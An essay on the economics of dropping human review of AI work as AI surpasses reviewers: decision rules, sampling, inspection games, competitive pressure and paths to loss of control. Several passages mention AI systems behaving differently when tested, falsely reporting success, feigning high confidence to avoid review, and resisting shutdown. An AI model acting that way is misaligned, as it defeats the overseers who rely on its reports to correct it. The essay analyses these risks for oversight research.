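# The economic pressure to stop checking AI work once AI outperforms people, and what it means for catastrophic risk

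## What does it mean to check an AI's work, and what changes when the AI is better than the checker?

Organisations that give work to AI usually have a person check the results. An engineer reads the code that an AI system wrote, or a doctor confirms the diagnosis it suggested. Checking takes time and money, and organisations do it on the assumption that the reviewer can tell good work from bad. That assumption becomes weaker once an AI system does the task better than its reviewer, but checking still takes time and money. Some researchers argue that firms will then stop checking for ordinary business reasons, and that people could lose control of AI systems as a result.

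The argument has four steps. First, AI surpasses the people who review its work. Second, checking is no longer worth its cost, because each review costs at least as much as before, catches fewer mistakes and sometimes replaces a right answer with a wrong one. Third, competition pushes more firms to stop checking, because a firm that keeps its reviewers is slower and more expensive than rivals that don't. Fourth, human control weakens as more decisions take effect without anyone examining them. A serious error can then spread a long way before anyone notices, and so can the effects of a *misaligned* system, one that pursues something other than what its developers or users intended.

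Versions of this chain of argument have circulated for some time. AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from loss of control through inferiority* starts from driving, where human control of a car may soon become a disadvantage and a rarity, and extends the pattern to every use of human judgement. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) adds the economic motive. It argues that replacing human managers comes to seem inevitable because anything else "courts immediate economic disadvantage", and that people lose control through small decisions that each look sensible. Both offer little evidence for the argument, and both combine claims that don't imply one another. A firm may find that checking is no longer worth the money but continue because the law requires it. Or firms may stop checking and end up with some bad invoices but no catastrophe.

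### Forms of checking

Checking, or verification, means finding out whether an AI's output is correct and does what somebody wanted, by some means other than trusting the AI. Asking the AI whether it is sure and believing its answer does not count. Acting on an output without checking it is *unverified deference*. Whether the output does what somebody wanted is harder to establish than whether it is correct. *The Verification Horizon*, a paper on AI agents that write software, argues that any verifier people can build is only a proxy for their intent, because they never spell out that intent in full. A program can therefore pass every test its owner wrote and still not do what the owner had in mind.

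The most thorough method is to review every output, as a pharmacist reads each prescription before handing over the medicine. This costs more as the amount of work grows. *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs* (2026) describes this problem in research, where a better AI lets one person produce many more plausible papers for almost nothing, but somebody still has to check them one by one.

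Checking a sample takes less work than checking everything. A jam factory, for example, opens one jar in a thousand. Someone who picks 100 invoices at random from a large batch and finds no mistakes can be about 95% confident that fewer than 3% of the batch are wrong. But this doesn't identify the bad invoices among the rest, and it provides very little evidence about rare disasters. If one output in 10,000 is disastrous, a random sample of 100 will include no disastrous outputs about 99 times in 100.

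Another method is to wait for the outcome. A homeowner who cannot judge a roofer's work can see whether the roof leaks in the first heavy rain. This needs no expertise, and it works however much better the roofer is than the homeowner, but it reveals a bad roof only after water has damaged the house.

Finally, people can assess the system as a whole and then leave it alone. A driving examiner watches a learner for less than an hour, and the licence then covers decades of unsupervised driving. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, doubt that this approach works for AI agents, which carry out many steps on their own. Developers build agents to work flexibly, so nobody can list in advance everything an agent might do, and testing multi-step behaviour thoroughly costs more than most users can afford. Learners also drive more carefully for the examiner,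 and AI models can likewise behave differently when tested. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the evidence with guidance from more than 100 experts, found that it had become more common for models to distinguish test settings from real use.

The timing of a check also matters. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a paper from the European Data Protection Supervisor, separates oversight before deployment, during operation and in later audits. It says oversight during operation may matter most, because a person can still step in before the decision takes effect. That chance to step in makes little difference for a misfiled email, but it makes a large difference when an AI is about to delete a database with no backup, since an audit the following month can't recover the data.

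### In the loop and on the loop

Discussions of oversight rely heavily on two phrases. With a person *in the loop*, the system waits for a human decision before it continues. With a person *on the loop*, the system keeps running while someone watches and can intervene. chiefmartec's *Not all humans in the loop are equal* defines both phrases this way. A coding agent that asks permission before each deletion has a person in the loop. If it deletes files while an engineer watches the log and can stop it, the engineer is on the loop. The military also uses "out of the loop" for systems that act with no one in either role. These phrases matter in policy. DiNapoli (2026), in *The End of the Loop*, notes that the White House forbids US agencies to use AI to remove the human "in the loop" from actions critical to a president's decision to start or end the use of nuclear weapons.

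"In the loop" and "on the loop" describe where a person stands, but neither guarantees that the person checks anything. Someone who clicks "approve" two hundred times in an afternoon without reading is in the loop and is practising unverified deference. Mitchell and colleagues call this "approval fatigue", where agents keep asking and users stop paying attention to what they approve. EDPS concludes that when an operator accepts an output mainly because a machine produced it, the decision is in effect automated. Its example is the police force in Durham, England, which introduced a tool in 2017 to score suspects' risk of reoffending. Officers kept the final say over custody, but in practice they frequently followed the score. A person on the loop has a different problem, which is having enough time to intervene. The human behind the wheel of a self-driving car can help only if there are enough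 seconds left to react.

### Active and passive loss of control

Approving AI work without reading it is a small example of the loss of control that AI safety researchers discuss on a much larger scale. The first full *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025) defines loss of control as a scenario in which general-purpose AI systems come to operate outside anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining it. In *active* loss of control, the systems behave in ways that undermine human control, for instance by obscuring what they are doing or making themselves hard to shut down. In *passive* loss of control, people delegate important decisions to systems too opaque, complex or fast for meaningful oversight, or they stop overseeing systems because they trust them and nobody requires them to look. The report adds that competition can push companies and governments to delegate more than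 they would otherwise choose.

The 2026 edition describes loss of control in slightly stronger terms, as a situation where regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. It focuses on the active kind and puts the passive kind in a footnote, though its chapter on human autonomy covers related ground. Bengio and colleagues describe automation bias in that chapter as the tendency to rely too heavily on automated outputs and discount information that contradicts them. Researchers have found this bias in fields from aviation to medical diagnosis.

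Other definitions of losing control would classify the same facts differently. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) quotes the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which describes humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. By that definition, a firm that never looks at its AI's work but could still switch the system off has not yet lost control. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. Control in this sense comes in degrees, so people can lose some of it to AI far short of superintelligence, and a company might lose control of its own software but not of its budget.

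Bengio's definition of loss of control is useful for the argument about checking because it includes having no way to regain control. A firm that stops checking AI work and can start again the next day has taken a risk but has not lost control. It gets much closer to losing control once nobody on its staff can do the work any more.

### When checking is easier than doing

A reviewer does not always need to be as good as the author. Filling in a hard sudoku can take an hour, but checking a finished one only requires confirming that every row, column and box contains each digit once and that the printed clues are unchanged. Someone who could never have solved the puzzle can do this, however capable the solver was. Wei's *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* collects cases like this, along with others where checking is as hard as doing the work, or harder. Adding two 900-digit numbers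 takes about as long to check as to do. Fact-checking an essay can take longer than writing it. Proposing a diet of bison and broccoli takes one sentence, but finding out whether it is good for people would take years.

The P versus NP question is a famous version of this contrast in computer science. Scientific American's *The Math Mystery That Connects Sudoku, Flight Schedules and Protein Folding* explains that the question is whether the problems computers can solve efficiently, called P, are the same as the problems whose solutions they can verify efficiently, called NP. Even if the two sets differ, as is usually believed, checking isn't always easier than doing, because NP by definition excludes every problem that lacks an efficient check. For example, anyone can write a program that eventually stops, but no general method can determine for every program whether it will stop.

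A reviewer of a ten-year business plan can check the sums and look up the quoted figures. But the plan's worth depends on guesses about customers, rivals and prices. The outcome won't be known for ten years, and even then nobody can rerun the decade with a different plan. If the AI is the better strategist, a step that looks wrong to the reviewer may be a blunder or the best idea in the document, and the reviewer lacks the ability to tell which. *Ascertaining Learning* (2026), a paper on university mathematics, gives a general rule that oversight takes less effort than the work only where a "bounded check" exists, roughly a limited test that settles the matter. Elsewhere, oversight takes essentially the competence needed to do the work, and often more, since a plausible error is harder to catch than to avoid.

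People can sometimes make a check easier by preparing for it. Wei's examples are an answer key for a mathematics contest and a good set of test cases for a program. Somebody makes these once and can then use them to check any number of answers. A manager can also refuse a plan that she cannot follow and ask for a simpler one, but this gives up some of the quality that made the AI attractive, and it is a weak defence against an AI that has become good at producing work that looks right.

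Wei holds that the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train AI to do it. This suggests that AI will first outperform people on tasks that are easy to check, which would be reassuring. *Ascertaining Learning* holds that AI is most useful for ill-structured and unfamiliar problems, where no bounded check exists. Both views can be true, because developers can train a general-purpose system on easily checked tasks and customers can then use it for everything else.

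### What "better" leaves open

When people say an AI system outperforms humans, they usually mean on average. Suppose a clerk gets 20 out of 1,000 insurance claims wrong, and each error costs $100. An AI system gets only two wrong, but one error costs $100 and the other costs $50,000. The system makes a tenth as many errors, but they cost $50,100 in total, compared with $2,000 for the clerk's.

AI systems can also make strange errors. In 2016 a Tesla on Autopilot failed to detect a white truck crossing the road against a bright sky. EDPS uses this fatal crash to show what happens when conditions fall outside a system's training. The system's average performance over ordinary miles would not reveal a gap like that. Copies of one model also share the same gaps, so two hundred copies doing accounting may all make the same mistake on the same day, while two hundred human accountants would make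 different ones.

Higher volume can also outweigh better accuracy. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) describes a hypothetical agency that reviews applications. If AI triples the number of applications and better screening halves the agency's error rate, the agency makes one and a half times as many harmful approvals as before.

So a reviewer who is worse than the AI on average may still be useful, just as a proofreader who could not have written a novel can still find a missing word in it. The reviewer has to catch the particular errors that the AI makes, and that depends partly on knowing things the AI does not. *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* (2026), a study of policing, argues that such knowledge let people oversee older, narrow tools. The tool gave a score, and the officer asked whether it made sense in the wider circumstances. A general-purpose system instead delivers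 a long, fluent analysis of the kind the analyst would have written, and reviewing it properly takes the time and expertise that the system was supposed to free up. The paper concludes that such systems deliver the promised automation only to the extent that people relax their oversight. That is too strong for work that is easy to check, such as software with a good set of tests, but it seems about right for the ten-year plan.

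By late 2026 AI was better than its reviewers at some tasks but not others. AI systems had proved famous open problems in mathematics, and agents often finished software jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more. The same systems still sometimes got questions wrong that most people find easy, especially questions about pictures. Bengio and colleagues call this unevenness "jagged". So some mathematicians and programmers were already checking work they could not have produced themselves, while a person checking an AI's description of a photograph was often still the better judge.

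## When does it pay a firm to stop checking?

A check saves a firm money when the mistakes it prevents would have cost more than the reviewer's time plus the mistakes the reviewer adds. Suppose a company's AI system writes small software updates for its customers, and an engineer reads each update before release. A share *p* of the updates contain an error, and the engineer catches a share *d* of those errors (the catch rate). If an error that reaches customers costs the company *L*, each check saves *p·d·L* on average.

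Against this, the check costs *c* in the engineer's time. She also makes mistakes on good updates. A share 1 − *p* of the updates are correct, and she wrongly rejects or changes a share *f* of them, the false overturn rate, at a cost of *M* each time. So checking pays when

*p·d·L* > *c* + (1 − *p*)·*f·M*

Suppose, using illustrative numbers, that both kinds of mistake cost $2,000 and a check costs $20. The AI gets 10% of updates wrong, and the engineer catches 70% of the errors but spoils 2% of the good updates. On average, each check then saves $140 and costs $56 ($20 for her time and $36 for the updates she spoils), so the company should keep checking.

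Then the company buys a better AI that gets only 1% of updates wrong. The remaining errors are rarer and harder to see, so suppose the engineer now catches 40% of them. Each check is now worth $8 on average but costs $59.60, so the company loses an average of $51.60 per check.

Hiring a better engineer would not change the answer. Someone who caught every error and never spoiled a good update would save the company $20 per check, which is exactly what the check costs. Making the check free would not help either. In 1,000 updates the engineer fixes four errors and spoils about 20 good updates, so customers get worse software than if nobody had looked. When both kinds of mistake cost the same, even a free check makes results worse once *p* falls below *f*/(*d* + *f*), which is about 4.8% here. Both thresholds rise as the catch rate falls:

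| Catch rate | A $20 check loses money below an error rate of | A free check makes results worse below an error rate of |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 3.3% | 2.2% |
| 70% | 4.2% | 2.8% |
| 40% | 7.1% | 4.8% |
| 10% | 25% | 16.7% |

People do overrule machines that are right. In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026) had people judge whether statements were true while seeing an AI's assessment. When the AI was confident, people were less accurate than the AI alone, mostly because they gave their own opinions too much weight. The economists also estimated that with GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model of mid-2026, the best possible division of work between people and AI would be only negligibly more accurate than leaving everything to the AI.

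A firm can shrink this problem by having the engineer's objection only send the update back for a second look. If that second look costs $50, false overturns add about $1 to each check instead of $39.60, which brings the cost of a check to about $21. The check still gains only $8, so the company would still stop checking, but it would save much less by doing so.

### Checking some of the work

The 1% error rate is an average, and the errors may not be spread evenly. Suppose the AI marks 100 of every 1,000 updates as uncertain, and those 100 contain nine of the ten errors. The error rate among the marked updates is then 9%, so even at a catch rate of 40%, each check gains $72 on average, which is more than the $56.40 it costs. The company should check those 100 and release the other 900 unread.

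*Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) works out this kind of policy for software that reads invoices and bank statements. Its rule is to review an item only if its chance of being correct is below 1 − *r* − *c*/*L*, where *r* is the chance that the item is still wrong after review. This matches the rule above when the two kinds of mistake cost the same. Under this rule, no single confidence threshold suits every item. A firm might accept a product description that is 95% likely to be right but have a person check an account number that is 99% likely to be right.

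A firm that "stops checking" will often still have people review cases, but only those the AI is unsure about. This catches errors in those cases, but not errors that the AI makes confidently, or a misaligned system that reports high confidence to avoid review.

The firm could also do without the AI. *AI-Augmented Research* (2026) compares ignoring an AI's answer, verifying it and trusting it. If verification is cheap enough, people should ignore unreliable answers, trust very reliable ones and verify those in between. As verification gets more expensive, the middle range shrinks. Above a certain cost it disappears, and people should ignore the AI's answers until they are reliable enough to trust without checking.

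*The Checking Problem* (2026), on AI in regulated firms, applies similar reasoning to whole kinds of work. Copying fields out of a document takes much longer than checking them, so a tool can pay for itself even if someone reviews everything. In judgement-heavy work, checking a decision costs nearly as much as making it, so reviewing everything cancels the saving. A firm with that kind of work can do without AI or use it unchecked, but it gains little from using it and checking everything.

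### What careful checking costs

The example assumed that a check still costs $20 as the AI improves. That probably makes checking look more worthwhile than it is, because a reviewer who almost never finds anything has little reason to look hard. *Flow-by-Flow* notes that inspectors miss a larger share of rare targets, so verifying very accurate output can cost more rather than less.

Yin, Su and Li (2026), in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, study what a firm must pay to keep its reviewers careful when it cannot see how hard they try. Suppose reading an update carefully takes effort worth $2 to the engineer, and the company pays her a bonus for every update that turns out to be right. At an error rate of 10% and a catch rate of 70%, her care changes the outcome for seven updates in 100, so the bonus must be at least $29 to make the effort worthwhile. At an error rate of 1%, her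 care changes the outcome for seven in 1,000, and the bonus must be at least $286. The company pays it on nearly every update, since nearly all are right anyway. Yin and colleagues prove that under simple bonuses like this one, pay must grow at least in proportion to 1/*p*, where *p* is the error rate. Cleverer schemes may slow the growth, but if pay depends only on accuracy, it still rises without limit as the AI approaches perfection.

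Their result extends earlier work by Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon of the Wharton School. According to the Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*, a rational manager might respond by delaying better AI, relying on the AI alone and accepting occasional failures, or preferring a less reliable system because it keeps people alert.

Yin and colleagues propose planting errors. If the company puts a deliberate mistake into 5% of the updates the engineer sees and pays her $58 for each one she catches, reading carefully is worth her effort however accurate the AI is. The bonuses come to about $2 per update. The planted mistakes have to look like the AI's own, or she will learn to spot only the planted ones.

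A reviewer can also decide how long to spend on each item. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, models checking as a search in which each extra minute is less likely to turn up an error. In his example, an error takes five minutes on average to find, ten minutes to repair and ten hours to deal with if it slips through. With these numbers, checking is worthwhile only if more than about 0.85% of drafts are wrong. Above that rate, a reviewer who checks for the right length of time still lets through errors at about 0.85%. Better AI lets her spend less time checking, but the finished work gets no more accurate until she stops checking altogether. The model assumes that she never damages a correct draft. If she sometimes did, the threshold would be higher.

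The reviewer's interests may also differ from her employer's. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models a worker who can do a task herself, give it to an AI and check the result, or give it to an AI without checking. She bears the effort of checking but only part of the loss from a mistake, so she may stop checking when the firm would want her to continue, even if she is neither lazy nor wrong about the AI. In the model, a tiny change in her skill or the AI's can move her from careful checking to none, so a manager might not see a gradual decline first.

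### When the damage falls on other people

A similar gap exists between a firm and everybody else. Suppose one update in a million contains an error that shuts down computers around the world and does $10 billion of damage. The firm can lose at most $100 million, because that would bankrupt it, and the law may limit its liability further. At least $9.9 billion is therefore *external harm*, damage that falls on people other than the firm that chose whether to check.

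If the engineer catches 40% of these errors too, each check saves the company a further $40 on average. Its total gain is $48, less than the $59.60 cost of the check, so it still stops checking. For society, the further saving is $4,000 and the total gain is $4,008, about 67 times the cost of the check. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) describes deployment without verification as "privately rational" because the firm keeps the gains while others carry much of the risk.

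The company's decision is close, however. It would keep checking if it stood to lose a little over $129 million instead of $100 million. It would also keep checking if a rejection triggered only the $50 second look, because a check would then cost $21 and gain $48. A modest change in the rules or office procedure might make checking worthwhile in a case like this.

Nearly all of society's $4,008 gain comes from catching the disastrous error, so whether society benefits from checking depends mainly on how often the engineer catches it. An engineer who catches 40% of ordinary errors may catch far fewer disastrous ones. If she catches 4% of them, society gains $408 per check, still well above the $59.60 cost. If she catches fewer than about 0.5%, society gains less than the check costs, and it too would be better off if the company stopped checking and spent the money on another safeguard.

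Once an AI makes few ordinary errors, the case for having people check its work depends on their catching the rare, severe ones. Anyone who defends the check has to show both that such an error would be disastrous and that a reviewer would have a reasonable chance of noticing it.

Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, reaches a similar conclusion about whole economies. In his model, the right amount to spend depends on the size of the risk, the value of the lives at stake and how much the risk falls when spending rises. With a 1% risk of extinction and fairly cautious assumptions about the rest, he arrives at about 1.8% of GDP a year. But the right amount can be zero if the risk is low and spending does little to reduce it.

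### Monitoring someone who responds to it

So far we have assumed that the AI's error rate is the same whether or not anyone checks. Economists who study monitoring usually assume instead that the party being monitored will take advantage of not being watched.

In *Optimal Contracts and Competitive Markets with Costly State Verification*, Townsend (1979) considers an investor who puts money into a project whose earnings only the owner can see. An audit reveals the earnings but costs money. If audits can't be random, the best contract has the owner pay a set amount, with an audit only when he says the project earned too little to cover it. He has no reason to exaggerate his earnings, so good reports need no audit. Townsend also shows that random audits can do better than any non-random rule.

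An AI system that developers have rewarded for finishing tasks is more likely to falsely report a success than a failure. People therefore need to check the successes it reports, which make up most of its reports, and not only the failures.

Game theorists call the more general problem an inspection game. *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) traces the subject to arms control problems of the 1960s and surveys later uses such as auditing and environmental surveillance. Suppose a bus ticket costs $3 and the fine for riding without one is $60. A passenger who cares only about money will pay if the chance of meeting an inspector is above 5%. If the bus company never inspects, he rides free. But if everybody pays, the company has no reason to employ inspectors, and once it dismisses them he rides free again. Neither always inspecting nor never inspecting is stable, so both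 sides end up acting partly at random.

A bus company can do better by committing to inspect 6% of rides even when it catches nobody, because then everybody pays. *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2014) analyses an inspector with a limited number of visits to spread over a longer period. If the inspector commits in advance to a random schedule, the inspected party acts legally for as long as visits remain. This commitment is hard to keep because every inspection that finds nothing looks like wasted money.

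*AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (Agarwal, Lin and colleagues, 2026) applies this reasoning to an AI that solves problems and an auditor that may examine its answers. If a persuasive wrong answer earns the solver anything extra, good behaviour with no audits is not a stable outcome. At equilibrium, the audit rate equals the gain from misbehaving divided by the gap between reward and punishment. If the gain is 1 and the gap is 10, the auditor checks 10% of answers. Doubling the gap cuts that to 5%, but the solver misbehaves just as often, because its rate of misbehaviour depends on the auditor's costs and rewards. Heavier penalties therefore reduce auditing in this model without improving behaviour. *Adaptive Contracts for Cost-Effective AI Delegation*, on paying for work done by AI, finds a related incentive to inspect less often and raise payments to compensate.

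Whether any of this applies to a firm's AI depends on why the AI makes mistakes. Many AI errors are like those of a calculator with a faulty chip, which is wrong equally often whether or not anyone audits it. When Agarwal, Lin and colleagues write about incentives, they mean only that training makes a behaviour more likely, so a model that no longer learns won't get worse because one customer stopped reading its work.

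The error rate can still depend on checking. Models that can tell tests from real use might also tell checked work from unchecked work, and behave differently. A developer might also train its next model on which outputs customers accepted, so that every unnoticed error counts as a success. If either happens, checking was partly responsible for the 1% error rate that persuaded the company to stop checking.

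### Knowing the error rate

The decision rule also assumes that the firm knows *p*. *Human-AI-Powered Hypothesis Testing* (2026) starts from the same assumption about an AI's accuracy, then notes that in practice people have to estimate it from cases with both an AI answer and a human-verified one. A firm that stops checking no longer collects such cases, so its last estimate can become outdated as the AI vendor updates the model and customers send in new kinds of work.

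Other figures are a poor substitute. A firm will know how much work the AI finishes without help, and it may have scores from an automatic verifier. *Principled Human-AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows* (2026) proves that letting more answers through can either raise or lower the error rate among them, so a firm can't tell from either figure whether the work is good enough. Customer complaints help when errors are obvious and appear quickly. Similarly, Von Stengel points out that inspectors normally don't find out about violations that took place while they were away.

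In Lijo's model, underestimating an AI's error rate wastes more time than overestimating it. A worker who thinks the AI errs a tenth as often as it really does saves about 12 minutes per task at first, but loses about 34 minutes overall after the extra errors are dealt with. Overestimating the error rate by the same factor loses only seven minutes. Lijo also ran an experiment in which one AI model checked briefs that another had drafted from company filings, each containing nine figures. When he told the reviewer that the drafter erred a tenth as often as it really did, the reviewer checked seven fewer figures per brief and missed a wrong one in 22.5% of briefs, compared with none when given the true rate. The experiment tested a single model that had been told the costs explicitly, so it shows little about people, but the effect is in the direction the decision rule would predict.

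The obvious remedy is to keep checking a random sample. Lijo calculates that a firm needs 352 audited drafts in a row without an error to be 95% confident that the error rate is below his 0.85% threshold for stopping. At $20 each, the audits would cost about $7,000, which most firms could afford.

But his calculation assumes an audit that finds every error, and the engineer in the example falls far short of that. With the better AI, she would object to about 2.4% of updates, correctly for 0.4% and wrongly for about 2%. If the AI were perfect, she would still object to about 2%. To tell these two cases apart, the company would need thousands of checks and would also have to know how often she is wrong. It could measure how often she catches errors and how often she rejects good updates by giving her a mix of good updates and planted errors. Otherwise, it would need a slower and more thorough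 audit for its sample.

Sampling is more useful when errors are related. The decision rule assumes that errors in different updates are independent, but copies of one model tend to repeat the same mistake. Suppose a single flaw affects 100 of this month's 10,000 updates. An engineer who reads 500 at random and catches 40% of the errors she sees has about an 87% chance of noticing the flaw at least once, and the company can then search for the other 99 cases. That catch is worth much more than the $2,000 in the formula. Reading more updates won't help if she never recognises the flaw.

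Sampling is too expensive a way to rule out an error that happens once in a million updates. Ruling out that rate with 95% confidence would take about three million perfectly accurate audits that all found no error, which would cost $60 million at $20 each.

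## Would competition force careful firms to follow?

A firm with no rivals can keep checking AI work for as long as it can afford to. Competition makes this harder because customers compare firms on price and speed, and checking raises prices and makes customers wait.

### The bottleneck

Suppose an AI system writes a software update in 10 minutes and an engineer takes 30 minutes to check it, so the customer waits 40 minutes. A new model that writes ten times faster cuts the wait only to 31 minutes, because the engineer still needs 30. Dropping the check would then cut the wait to one minute, making the company 31 times faster, whereas with the old model it would have made the company four times faster. A faster AI therefore increases the reward for removing the engineer, even if it makes as many mistakes as the old one.

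The company could hire more engineers. Thirty could check the 60 updates that one copy of the new AI writes each hour, but at $20 a check that would cost $1,200 an hour, and each customer would still wait 31 minutes. Extra engineers also don't speed up a project in which each step depends on the one before. A project with 20 such steps takes 20 minutes if nobody checks anything and more than ten hours if someone checks every step. Checking only the finished project might add two hours, but by then an early mistake may have affected all the later steps.

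Growiec (2026), in the seminar slides *The Economics of Transformative AI*, applies this reasoning to whole economies. He argues that human decisions are often a bottleneck and that the largest gains come when machines run a process from start to finish. As long as one step needs a person, buying more computers achieves little because work piles up at that step. Once machines can do every step, a firm can grow just by buying more of them. Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, add that a firm may want to keep some decisions for its staff but have to hand those decisions to machines when its rivals don't limit themselves this way.

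Growiec also describes futures in which full automation is impossible and human thinking remains the bottleneck. In his framework, income tends to go to whatever is scarce, so the people doing the last human steps, such as reviewers, would earn more, and each check would become more expensive. In the model in *Data-Driven Automation* (2026), when tasks are poor substitutes for one another, capital flows towards the tasks that lag behind, and the economy approaches full automation in the long run.

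These theoretical models treat human work as something that a machine has to replace, but a firm can drop checking without replacing it. A car maker can save time by skipping the final inspection, but not by leaving off the wheels. Checks may therefore disappear sooner than other human steps that take just as long.

### A game between two firms

Suppose two firms sell the same software. If both check their AI's work, each earns 10. If one stops, it can deliver faster and charge less, so it earns 14 and the careful firm earns 4. If both stop, neither has an advantage over the other. Lower prices pass most of the savings to customers, errors cost both firms something, and each earns 8. The table shows what one firm earns:

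| | The other firm checks | The other firm stops |
|---|---|---|
| This firm checks | 10 | 4 |
| This firm stops | 14 | 8 |

Stopping earns 4 more in both columns, so it is strictly dominant, meaning that it does better than any alternative whatever the other firm does. Both firms therefore stop, and each earns 8 instead of the 10 it would earn if both kept checking, which makes this a prisoner's dilemma. A promise to keep checking would not help by itself, because each firm gains 4 by breaking it.

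Suppose customers pay extra for checked work, which adds 5 to the earnings of any firm that checks. Checking then earns a firm 15 rather than 14 if the other firm checks, and 9 rather than 8 if the other firm stops. Each firm now earns more by checking, whatever the other does, so both check and earn 15. Any premium above 4 is enough to make checking the better choice.

If customers pay the premium only when one firm checks and the other doesn't, each firm does best by doing the opposite of the other. One ends up checking and earns 9, while the other sells unchecked work and earns 14. Many markets look like this, with a careful, expensive seller alongside a cheap one.

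Stopping can also be the dominant choice without creating a dilemma. If the checks caught very little, both firms might earn 12 after stopping, which is more than before, and competition would have ended wasteful spending.

Stopping checks is therefore "dominant" only if buyers can't tell checked work from unchecked work, or won't pay for the difference. If no buyer can tell, a firm can stop checking, claim that it still checks, and collect the premium. It then earns 19 instead of 15 when its rival is honest. If some buyers can tell, a firm that checks honestly earns an extra 5 multiplied by those buyers' share of the market, so more than 80% of buyers would have to recognise checked work for honest checking to be more profitable than falsely claiming to check.

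Most of the harm must also fall on people outside the firm. If unchecked errors cost the firm an extra 5 in refunds and lawsuits, a firm that stops checking earns 9 instead of 14 when the other firm checks, and 3 instead of 8 when it doesn't, so checking earns more in both cases.

Finally, a rival must be able to stop checking first and profit before anyone responds. Suppose the table shows monthly earnings and the other firm also stops after one month. The firm that stopped first gains 4 in that month and loses 2 in every later month, so by the fourth month it is worse off than if it had kept checking. Two firms that foresee this might both keep checking. But this restraint breaks down if the first firm to stop can lock in its new customers, or if there are 50 firms and nobody can see which have stopped.

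### Growth without intention

In the game, managers choose by comparing payoffs, but unchecked work could also spread without that comparison if firms that delegate more to AI grow faster than the rest. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) describes how this might happen. People check the AI's work carefully at first, but after months or years without a correction, firms remove the oversight to become more efficient. They then give the AI vaguer goals, access to bank accounts and the power to hire and fire. Firms that resist these changes lose business to their competitors.

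Hendrycks applies to AI systems the biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection: individuals must differ, later versions must resemble earlier ones, and some variants must spread faster than others. The conditions also fit firms' habits of checking AI work. Some firms check less than others, most keep their habits from year to year, and some grow faster. If the firms that check less grow faster, unchecked work will take up more of the economy even if no firm changes its policy.

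Competition could take a long time to force careful firms to follow. Suppose firms that don't check do 1% of an industry's work and grow by 10% a year, while the others grow by 5%. The firms that don't check would need about 99 years to reach half of the industry. If they grew by 50% a year instead, they would need about 13. Selection alone is therefore slow unless dropping checks brings very large gains, as the bottleneck argument suggests it might. Imitation would speed up the change, and Hendrycks expects firms with less capable AI designs to copy better ones.

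Occasional disasters would not necessarily reverse the trend. If serious errors bankrupted 1% of the unchecked firms each year, the group would still grow at about 8.9% instead of 10%. Bankruptcies would have to remove about 4.5% of the group a year to cancel its advantage over careful firms. Selection also offers no protection against an error that hits every firm at once for the first time.

Hendrycks notes that people may adopt an AI system because it appears useful, even if it isn't. Checking its work is one way to find out, so when buyers and firms check less, systems whose work only looks good are more likely to spread.

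His account of disappearing oversight is explicitly fictional. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) draws heavily on the same paper, so it adds little independent support for the selection argument, but it does give some historical examples. Ford, under pressure from imported cars, planned to develop the Pinto in only 25 months. The car's fuel tank could explode in a rear collision, and a jury later held Ford liable for deaths and injuries. Boeing rushed out an updated airliner to compete with Airbus, and two crashes killed 346 people. These cases show that competition can lead firms to neglect safety even when they later bear much of the cost. But a list of famous disasters can't show how often this happens, because it leaves out the firms that resisted the pressure.

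### When the rival is a state

*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* also describes a hypothetical case in which military commanders would prefer every country to automate less, but gradually hand control to AI because they don't trust their adversaries to hold back. AI also speeds up the fighting, which leaves people less time to decide and makes waiting for them a greater disadvantage. Growiec and Prettner suggest that the pressure to let AI make decisions is perhaps strongest in military applications.

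A state at war has no customers who will pay extra for careful decisions, and no court can reliably make it pay for the harm it does to others. It may also have far more to lose than a firm. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* argues that leaders might accept a 10% chance of human extinction if the alternative were a 99% chance of losing a war. *Superintelligence Strategy* warns that officials might tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control of AI rather than fall behind a rival.

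However, the commanders in the story would hold back from automating if they were certain that the other side would too, whereas a firm in the prisoner's dilemma gains by stopping its checks even if it is certain that the other firm will keep checking. A reliable way to inspect the other side's systems might therefore be enough to keep the commanders from automating. Inspection would not be enough if a country could win by automating while its rival held back, for instance through a surprise attack.

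States also don't automate everything they can. The White House rule that keeps a person in the loop for decisions about nuclear weapons shows that a government can choose slower decisions where a mistake would be worst.

### The case that AI is a normal technology

In the essay *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, 2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue instead that AI will transform the economy over decades, much as electricity did, and that people can stay in control. They expect mainly market forces to keep people in control, because poorly controlled AI makes too many errors to be good business.

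Their evidence comes partly from areas where errors have serious consequences. They compiled about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about individuals, such as predicting crime or setting insurance rates. Most still relied on simple, decades-old statistical methods. A sepsis prediction tool from the health software company Epic shows why caution makes sense. It did well in internal tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so in the tests it was partly copying the doctor's diagnosis. Self-driving cars took more than two decades to develop because safety limited how quickly companies could expand each round of testing.

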